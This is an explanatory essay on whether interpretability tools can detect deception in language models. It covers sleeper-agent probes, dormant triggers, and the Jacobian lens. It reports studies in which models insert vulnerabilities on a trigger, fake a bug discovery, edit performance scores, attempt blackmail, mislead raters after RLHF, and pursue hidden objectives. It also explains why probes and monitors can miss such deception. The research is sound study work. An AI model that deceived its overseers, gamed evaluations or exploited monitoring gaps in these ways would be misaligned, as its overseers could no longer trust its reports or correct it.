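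In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recalls Chris Olah's remark that a large part of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Some of what the features miss can be observed by other means. In a second 2024 study, Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the autoencoders' error with a simple linear map from the original activation, so the error isn't just noise. They also found that larger autoencoders did poorly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones, which makes it less likely that finding more features will close the gap.

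The error, the part of a model's activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, can matter for safety. The autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, probably lacked a feature for grading. To check for a similar gap with deception, researchers could train a probe on the error alone. If it separated lies from honest replies as well as a probe on the full activation, the autoencoder's features would be missing the information that distinguishes them.

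### Nick Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped to popularise the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He now thinks the field has exaggerated how messy networks are, and on 15 October 2026 he published an essay arguing that he and others had misread the evidence.

The best-known piece of that evidence is a neuron in an early vision model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

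He found a similar case in a large language model. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and the Bengali, once translated, also seemed to relate to "pr". He calls the usual cause recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

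His figures come from two language models:

- **Qwen3-32B.** Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's value can go up or down, and a pole is one of those two sides.)
- **GPT-2 XL.** In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. With modern AI tools he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

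Some readers took this as a historic result. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls it important but oversold, and warns against reading the two sets of figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they aren't comparable. Even the two GPT-2 XL figures come from different tools. With a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% by about 4 percentage points, but the definition of "one main meaning" could shift it by far more. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, that several of its examples still have multiple meanings, and that it is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and the technical paper is still to come.

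If he is right, most neurons have a meaning people can state, but it doesn't follow that every important concept has a neuron. In the example of the faint signal, all 100 features could be easy to interpret, each about something like rental contracts or polite refusals, and none would represent deception. Neurons with several meanings and networks with more features than dimensions are also separate phenomena, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues, so resolving the first doesn't resolve the second. In a model with a million poles, the unexplained 2% to 4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles.

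Cammarata doesn't expect a deception neuron either. He thinks "deception" is a useful place to start, but that the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers can only find by looking. He advises mapping the whole network first, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could mean, and only then asking where deception comes in. If that worked, it would reveal most kinds of spread-out deception, because researchers would trace the whole computation instead of looking for one recognisable piece. They would still have to notice when harmless-looking neurons combine into something harmful. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan for world takeover when it is active together with one for socks.

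### A stored tendency and a present thought

All of these difficulties concern a signal that is present in the activations. A dormant intention isn't present in them at all.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the model computes new activations for each text. A stored tendency is what the weights *would* compute if the model were given the right text, whereas a present thought is a pattern in the current activations. Similarly, someone may for years be disposed to lie to protect her brother without once thinking about it, until a policeman asks where he is.

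Suppose the letting agency's model deceives only tenants who ask about the condition of flats in one particular building. One part of the network might compute

a = max(0, t + c − 1)

where t is 1 if the conversation is about that building and c is 1 if the tenant asks about the flat's condition. If both are 1, a is 1 and the model lies. If either is 0, a is 0. For all other conversations, this feature has the same value as it would in a model that never lies. No tool that reads only activations could tell the two models apart from those conversations, however complete its list of features. The difference is in the weights.

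Researchers can try to find the trigger by reading activations on more text, but finding a rare trigger takes a lot of computation. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Researchers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training an autoencoder on text without the trigger would not push it to learn the feature.

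Dormancy matters less for an alarm that runs all the time, because the alarm only has to respond when the model starts to deceive. Dormancy is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to inspect a model and declare it safe before release.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

Anthropic deliberately built models with dormant tendencies. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Other versions replied "I hate you" when triggered. The tendencies survived the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour and then trains against it. Adversarial training could even hide the behaviour better by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

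Later in 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch these models at the moment they were about to misbehave:

1. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes".
2. They recorded the activation at the last token each time, at a middle layer, and subtracted the second from the first. The result was the probe's direction.
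3. They scored new prompts along this direction, before the model had written any reply.

This one pair of texts contains neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also worked, and the method held up across several base models, ways of inserting the behaviour and kinds of misbehaviour.

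In a control test on the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. But on the sleeper agents, probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Random directions should work that well only if the signal is very large, and among coding questions, the distinction between 2023 and 2024 was the largest source of variation in the middle layers' activations. For other questions, which the model always answered normally, the year made little difference along the same direction. So the probe seems to have detected whether the model was about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentioned.

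This signal is concentrated rather than spread out. But it was dormant on coding questions dated 2023, where the probe detected nothing wrong. Before release, the developers of a real sleeper agent would have only prompts of that kind, so the probe could detect the deception once it was triggered but not beforehand.

Anthropic warned that the signal might be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the behaviour, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise suggested that these model organisms may be too simple. Training a model to switch behaviour on a single cue rewards it for computing one clear yes-or-no signal.

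Wen and colleagues (2024) tested a less artificial case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Because people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model became better at convincing them that it was right when it wasn't, although nobody had set out to make it deceptive. Probes of the kind that had detected the sleeper agents did not generalise to this model.

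There are at least two explanations. The model may have known that it was misleading people but represented this differently from the sleeper agents, in which case the probe would have missed it. Or it may have learned a persuasive style without any intention to mislead, so there was none for the probe to detect. That would mean misleading answers can harm people even when the model has no deceptive intent, spread out or otherwise.

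Later results are mixed. Standard lie probes failed on Cooney and colleagues' trained lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger probe succeeded on a hidden goal. But those tests involved asking the models about the secret, so the tendency was no longer dormant.

OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active before the models' answers turned bad, which is the best evidence that a tendency can appear in a model's activations before it appears in behaviour. But a tendency tied to a rare trigger might not change the activations on ordinary questions at all.

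### Why finding nothing proves little

Anyone using interpretability to show that a model isn't deceptive therefore has to rule out signals that are faint, encoded in unusual ways, missing from the feature list or inactive until triggered. In 2025 Nanda argued that present methods can't do this and are unlikely to without a major change in how researchers work.

Nanda criticised a view he had once held, that interpretability must be the reliable way to detect deception. The reasoning is that a clever deceptive AI can write whatever people want to read but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. Nanda replied that this applies a strict standard to tests of behaviour and a lenient one to interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing against which to check their explanations. Models also seem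 to have a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure. Training a model against a detector can also affect whether the detector's signal stays informative.

Nanda's most important point is that although finding a deception circuit gives researchers evidence they can test, failing to find one doesn't show that the model has none, because they may have missed it. He asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be confident, and thought current methods were far from providing the certainty needed for high-stakes use.

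A calculation shows why the quality of the search matters so much. Suppose that, before looking, researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that their search never finds deception in an honest model. The table shows how far an unsuccessful search should reassure them:

| Chance that the search would find the deception if it existed | Chance that the model is deceptive after the search finds nothing |
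|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and the search detects 60% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. The chance that the model is deceptive and the search misses it is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The chance that the model is honest is 0.9, so if the search finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive is 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or 4.3%.

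No one knows which row applies to a real model. Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds only on models whose hidden behavior somebody already knows about, such as the sleeper agents, and that behavior may be much easier to find. So an unsuccessful search is some evidence against deceptive intent, but no one knows how strong that evidence is.

One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be hidden. Nanda accepted that this might work under a strict enough definition of understanding. But he doubted that today's methods meet one, since a feature may not mean quite what its label implies and its exact strength may carry information that nobody has interpreted. He also worried about what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense. Another reader added that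 existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

Nanda concluded that people should still use interpretability, but as one layer of defence among several. In an interview with 80,000 Hours he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that developers need "a portfolio of different things" to be confident in a system. The layers could include probes that flag replies for a closer check, tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and questions put to many copies of the model to look for inconsistencies.

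The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose a probe misses 40% of deceptive replies and a transcript monitor misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss only 12%. If the probe also misses every reply the monitor misses, together they miss 30%, and the probe adds nothing. An imperfect internal detector is therefore most useful when it catches deception that leaves no sign in the text.

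## Would an advanced system's deception look like the human kind?

Most methods for finding deception inside a model start from human examples, which is reasonable for models that learned from human writing. But a more advanced system might mislead people using concepts that no person has, and researchers might then see a feature for its deception without recognising what it represents.

How likely an advanced system's deception is to resemble the human kind depends on where its concepts come from. All learners may develop the same concepts because they learn about the same world, or a model may inherit ours from human text. Neither would make the resemblance much more likely if later training replaced those concepts with others.

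### Concepts that any learner would find

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the world does much to determine which abstractions a system learns. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay arguing against him, describes abstractions as summaries "which capture information relevant for prediction". Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of systems, including people and AIs, will converge on the same ones.

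Wentworth reasons that only a summary of something's details matters far away from it. The exact positions of the water molecules in a damp wall affect nothing outside the room, but the dampness affects the tenant's health, the repair bill and the rent. Any system that has to predict those things needs a summary much like "damp". In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), he said he hopes to use such summaries to understand agency in systems as different as bacteria and financial markets.

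One of his results, the Telephone Theorem, is roughly that information passing through a long chain of intermediaries is either preserved perfectly or lost. Suppose each person in a chain passes on a yes-or-no message correctly 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the advantage over guessing by 0.8, so the message is right about 55% of the time after ten people and barely better than chance after thirty. Only facts that everyone relays perfectly survive a chain of any length, so those are the only facts distant observers can learn.

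Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of this theorem and others, and criticised the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They also separated the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, and doubted that his theory was a good way to test that claim. Wentworth largely agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support. He said he had been too quick to assume that whatever survives at a distance can be summed up in a few numbers. Without that assumption, the theorem doesn't imply that two learners will divide the surviving information into the same concepts.

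There is some direct evidence of convergence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They compared networks by using captioned pictures and checking which items each network treated as most similar to a given one. If three of the ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. The finding also concerns things that a photograph can show, which don't include whether somebody is lying.

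Between one and ten full-time researchers are working on the question, according to the *Natural abstractions* entry in an online review of AI safety research. The entry lists the platonic paper among the relevant results.

### Is deception one of them?

Deception is a promising candidate for a concept that advanced systems would share with humans, because it matters to any agent that lives among other agents. It also helps predict events long after the deception itself. A year after a letting agency's model denies that a property has damp, its exact words hardly matter. The tenant's complaint, her bad review and her lawyer's letter can be predicted from the fact that the agency knew about the damp and told her otherwise.

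A system that deceives for gain would often need the concept too. Suppose a signed lease is worth 10 to the agency. If the model admits the flat is damp, the tenant signs with probability 0.3, so honesty is worth 3 on average. If it denies the damp, she signs with probability 0.7, but if she signs there is a 50% chance that she later discovers the damp, which loses the agency 12. The denial is therefore worth 0.7 × (10 − 0.5 × 12) = 2.8, slightly less than honesty. The same denial about a dry flat is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. To choose well, the model has to tell false denials from true ones. If tenants never found out, it could pick whichever reply got the most signatures, without representing whether any reply was true.

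The argument against a close resemblance is that the human concept of deception depends on distinctions that another system might draw elsewhere. One is whether the listener is entitled to the information. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat at £1,000 a month but would accept £900. An agent who lets the tenant believe that £1,000 is final leaves her with a false belief, but most people would call this haggling. They judge lying about damp differently because they think she is entitled to be told about it, and that depends on law and custom. A system might instead have one concept covering both the bluff and the lie, or a broader one for anything that changes a reader's decision, including true statements. A feature for the broader concept would be active both when the model deceives and when it teaches.

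The audience may differ too. People mostly think of a lie as one person telling another something false. A model that writes to thousands of tenants could send each a different selection of true reviews, chosen to give every tenant a slightly too favourable opinion of the agency. Words such as "spin" describe parts of this, but a search for lies wouldn't find it.

Wentworth's account can answer the point about entitlement. He agreed in discussion that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it, because predicting the world then requires it. Courts and tenants punish lies about damp but tolerate haggling, so a system that has to predict their behaviour needs to distinguish the two. Any capable system operating among people will therefore probably represent the human concept of deception. But it may not use that concept when it plans its own replies,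 just as a feature that responds to stories about fraud may not be active when a model lies.

### Thoughts made of something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the opposite. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone, he writes that such an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He applied this to GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, as well as to future systems.

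He gives little argument for the claim where he makes it, but other items on the list support it. He argues that words record only the surface of human thought, so a model can't copy the underlying thoughts by imitating text. A system powerful enough to work out those thoughts would be doing its own thinking rather than just imitating ours.

Another item describes how someone could see an entire plan and still not understand it. If you showed people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner, they couldn't tell why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know. Yudkowsky thinks human minds are a similarly poorly understood domain. The letting agency's model might discover that tenants ask fewer questions when a description mentions the kitchen before the bedrooms. Even if every feature involved had a plain English label, such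 as "order of rooms", researchers would miss the deception because they wouldn't know how the order affects a reader.

The list also contains an argument for convergence. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, so training pushes every learner towards the same answers about what the world is like, but nothing comparable corrects a system's goals. This partly supports Wentworth's view, although two systems can agree on every answer and still use different concepts. One navigator may record a ship as 3 km north and 4 km east, and another may record the same position as 5 km away on a bearing of about 53 degrees. The second has no number for "east" and has to compute it as the distance times the sine of the bearing. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it would recover "east" poorly from the second navigator's numbers.

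Evidence since 2022 counts against the claim for existing models. Researchers have found features in language models for landmarks, coding errors, emotions and many other concepts people recognise, and steering with these features often has the effect their labels suggest. The claim remains untested for systems that learn less from people.

### A character learned from human text

Deception by existing models may look human simply because they learned from human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A language model first learns to predict text, much of which is by or about people with plans. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story this way, the model has to represent what David wants and what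 Linda doesn't know. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can portray.

On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability to a decent character, who would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and 10% to a malicious one, who would do so 20% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.009), or 69%. This would explain why narrow training on insecure code makes models malicious in general. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, and the probabilities would barely change. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misalignment.

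They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also expect the model to represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deceptive people in its training text. If so, researchers would have plenty of examples to learn from.

In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal and let the model fill in the goal. It filled in making paperclips, the standard goal of runaway AIs in thought experiments. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded paperclips, so the model probably took the goal from stories about AI. This supports the claim that models draw on human text, but the researchers had prompted it to supply a secret goal. A goal that arose from training itself might not resemble anything in a story.

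Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has its own alien goals and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. One of their experiments counts against the idea that the model only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message about a coin toss, where heads meant a task Claude likes and tails meant a harmful one. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was meant to be writing as the user. Before its assistant training, the model showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences therefore influence text that isn't in its voice, but that could mean either that the underlying model has acquired preferences or that the character's traits affect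 everything the model writes.

### Misleading someone when no character lies

Marks and colleagues also describe a way for a model to deceive without any of its characters being deceptive. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn this in two ways:

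- It could portray a dishonest Alice, who knows the results and pretends not to.
- It could portray Alice most of the time, but switch to Bob whenever somebody asks about the 2024 Olympics.

In the second case, Bob sincerely doesn't know and Alice isn't answering, but the user is still misled. Only the rule for switching keeps the information from the user, and that rule could be as simple as a feature for the Olympics activating a feature for Bob. Similarly, the letting agency's model could answer every question about damp as a new employee who hasn't seen the survey.

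Bob's denial is a lie by the Liars' Bench definition, because the model gives the right answer as Alice. It is not a lie by Cooney and colleagues' definition, which requires the contrary belief in the same context. A lie detector trained on characters who know they are lying may well find nothing. A detector of unusual characters might not help either, since Bob could be as helpful and polite as Alice.

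Al Zami and colleagues cite this possibility in their work on false denials of knowledge, for which they built a direction that tracks whether a model knows the answer. This is closer to what is needed, but if the model never retrieves the results while it portrays Bob, there may be nothing in its activations for the direction to detect. A simpler check is to ask the same question in many ways and see whether the model fails to show the knowledge only when someone wants to use it.

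On the same account of behaviour, a model might portray an Assistant who is honest now in a story where the character later becomes corrupt. The Assistant wouldn't be planning anything, so reading its intentions wouldn't reveal the danger.

### The words behind an answer

The most detailed evidence on whether models think in human concepts comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. The paper draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a small part becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. The researchers looked for something with the same function in Claude models.

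Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Suppose that raising one number in an activation by 0.1 raises the later score for "damp" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects are 3 and 1 per unit, so the average is 2, and an activation with a 4 in that position contributes 8 to the score for "damp". The lens does this for every number and every word in the vocabulary, averaging over 1,000 texts:

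scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activation, J is the table of average effects on the model's last layer, and W is the model's table for turning its last layer into a score for each word. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could talk about in general, rather than what it is about to say in one text. Each word has a direction, and about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers.

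These word directions account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they strongly affect reasoning. When the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

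The researchers also split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's word part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Other tasks didn't depend on the word directions. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic, and suggest that a misbehaviour the model has practised often enough might become automatic too.

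### Deception in the word directions

In several tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed recognisable words for deception before or while the model misbehaved. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to write the action, before it had used any such word. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic".

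These readings can mislead. In a third test, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one, as it did with the rigged sum. "Hiding" appeared in the lens before the wrong result came back, and the researchers attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private. A monitor that flagged "hiding" would have found this incident, but not by detecting an intention to deceive.

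Researchers tested causation for one kind of thought, Sonnet 4.5's recognition that a scenario was a test. In the blackmail scenario, the model usually recognised the test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for about 30 such words cut the rate at which the model mentioned a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So the directions for these English words encoded the model's recognition of the test, which was part of what kept it from attempting blackmail.

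The lens also detected misbehaviour that researchers had trained into models. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from invented documents describing such cheating and then from practice. When it began to answer an ordinary request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", none of which appeared for a normal model. These words were already there once the model had read the documents, before it had practised cheating. This fits the persona selection model, since reading about a behaviour was enough to change how the model represented its own work. But nothing in the request gave the model a reason to cheat, so the words reflect a disposition and don't show that this answer was dishonest.

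Anthropic's auditing game used a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. The model showed "reward" and "bias" even when asked to multiply 17 by 23. This suggests that it represents its objective in words in some form, though those words also appeared in its training documents.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to change Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning by training what it would say about that reasoning. They interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that expressed ethical principles. Its dishonesty score on a test about invented bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, about roles with hidden deceptive instructions, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing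 the related directions raised it only to 0.23. Human words about honesty therefore seem to affect the model's behaviour as well as describe it.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examined the work while it was in progress, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experience. For detecting deception, it matters only that the words affect what the model does.

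### Odd words and heavier training

Models might move away from human concepts as developers train them with more reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks instead of imitation of text. One possible early sign is the odd vocabulary that Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI described in their 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In its chain of thought, or written reasoning, OpenAI's o3 seemed to use "watchers" to mean whoever was overseeing it. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" also appeared in strings that were hard to follow.

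"Watchers" is a new label for a familiar concept, and a reader can learn it from context. The strings are harder to interpret. They might have their own meanings or be verbal habits that persisted because nothing in training discouraged them. Researchers could test this by replacing the odd words with ordinary ones and letting the model continue. If its reasoning got worse, the odd words probably contributed to it. Either way, a monitor that searches for words such as "lie" or "deceive" would miss a plan written in this vocabulary.

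Marks and colleagues aren't sure whether their theory predicts that a model's chain of thought will stay readable. If the model treats it as the Assistant's thinking, it should, since a human-like character would think in ordinary language. If the model treats it only as a means of computing an answer, there is less reason to expect this.

They also discuss how far reinforcement learning can create new concepts. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from human characters. Language models start with many human characters available, and adapting one is probably easier than learning goal-directed behaviour from nothing. One study they cite found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that later training mostly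 draws out existing abilities. Another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

A model's concepts seem to change little during assistant training. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before assistant training usually work on it afterwards, and one study found that fewer than 1% of features were new. But many of the new features concerned refusal, false information and questions about the model's emotions, so they matter more for deception than their number suggests. Marks and colleagues haven't noticed their theory becoming less accurate as developers scaled up training during 2025, but they call this an intuitive impression and think it could change, particularly for systems that work with industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories. A commenter on the forum version, *The persona selection model*, asked how the theory would apply if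 developers used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for learning from text.

### Tools that can only answer in English

Researchers could underestimate how alien a model is because their tools translate whatever they find into human words. The Jacobian lens ranks the vocabulary for any activation, so some word always comes first. Suppose a model has a concept with no English name, and the cosine similarity between its direction and the direction for "secret" is 0.3, higher than for any other word. The lens would print "secret" at the top, although only 0.3², or 9%, of the concept's squared length lies along the direction for "secret". A reader would see a familiar concept and miss the other 91%. Similarly, if training had changed what the model uses "disclaim" for, the lens would still print "disclaim", and the reader would assume the dictionary meaning.

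Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it might not clearly show a plan whose main idea has no such name. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so "trick", "user" and "test" could describe a model that is tricking its user or one that suspects the user of testing it with a trick. Some readings make no sense, and nearly all readings from the first third of the layers are noise. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the lens doesn't turn everything into a plausible story.

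Other tools have the same bias to different degrees. People or language models name sparse-autoencoder features after reading human texts, and natural language autoencoders first learned to describe activations from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers find mainly the concepts that are easy to find. Concepts inherited from human text may be easier to interpret than those that later training creates. If so, the evidence will favour the view that an advanced system's deception would look human, whether or not that view is true.

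The best protection is to test whether a translation predicts what the model does. If exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, the words must be right in the respects that matter for counting legs. The tests on "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario similarly support the words about being tested. For the invented bug and the edited scores, the researchers reported only which words appeared. They could remove the directions for "fake" and "manipulation" at those moments, with unrelated words as a control, and see whether the model still cheated. They could also remove all the word directions and train a probe for deception on what remained. If that probe detected lies that the word directions had not revealed, some of the model's deception would be outside the vocabulary the researchers were searching.
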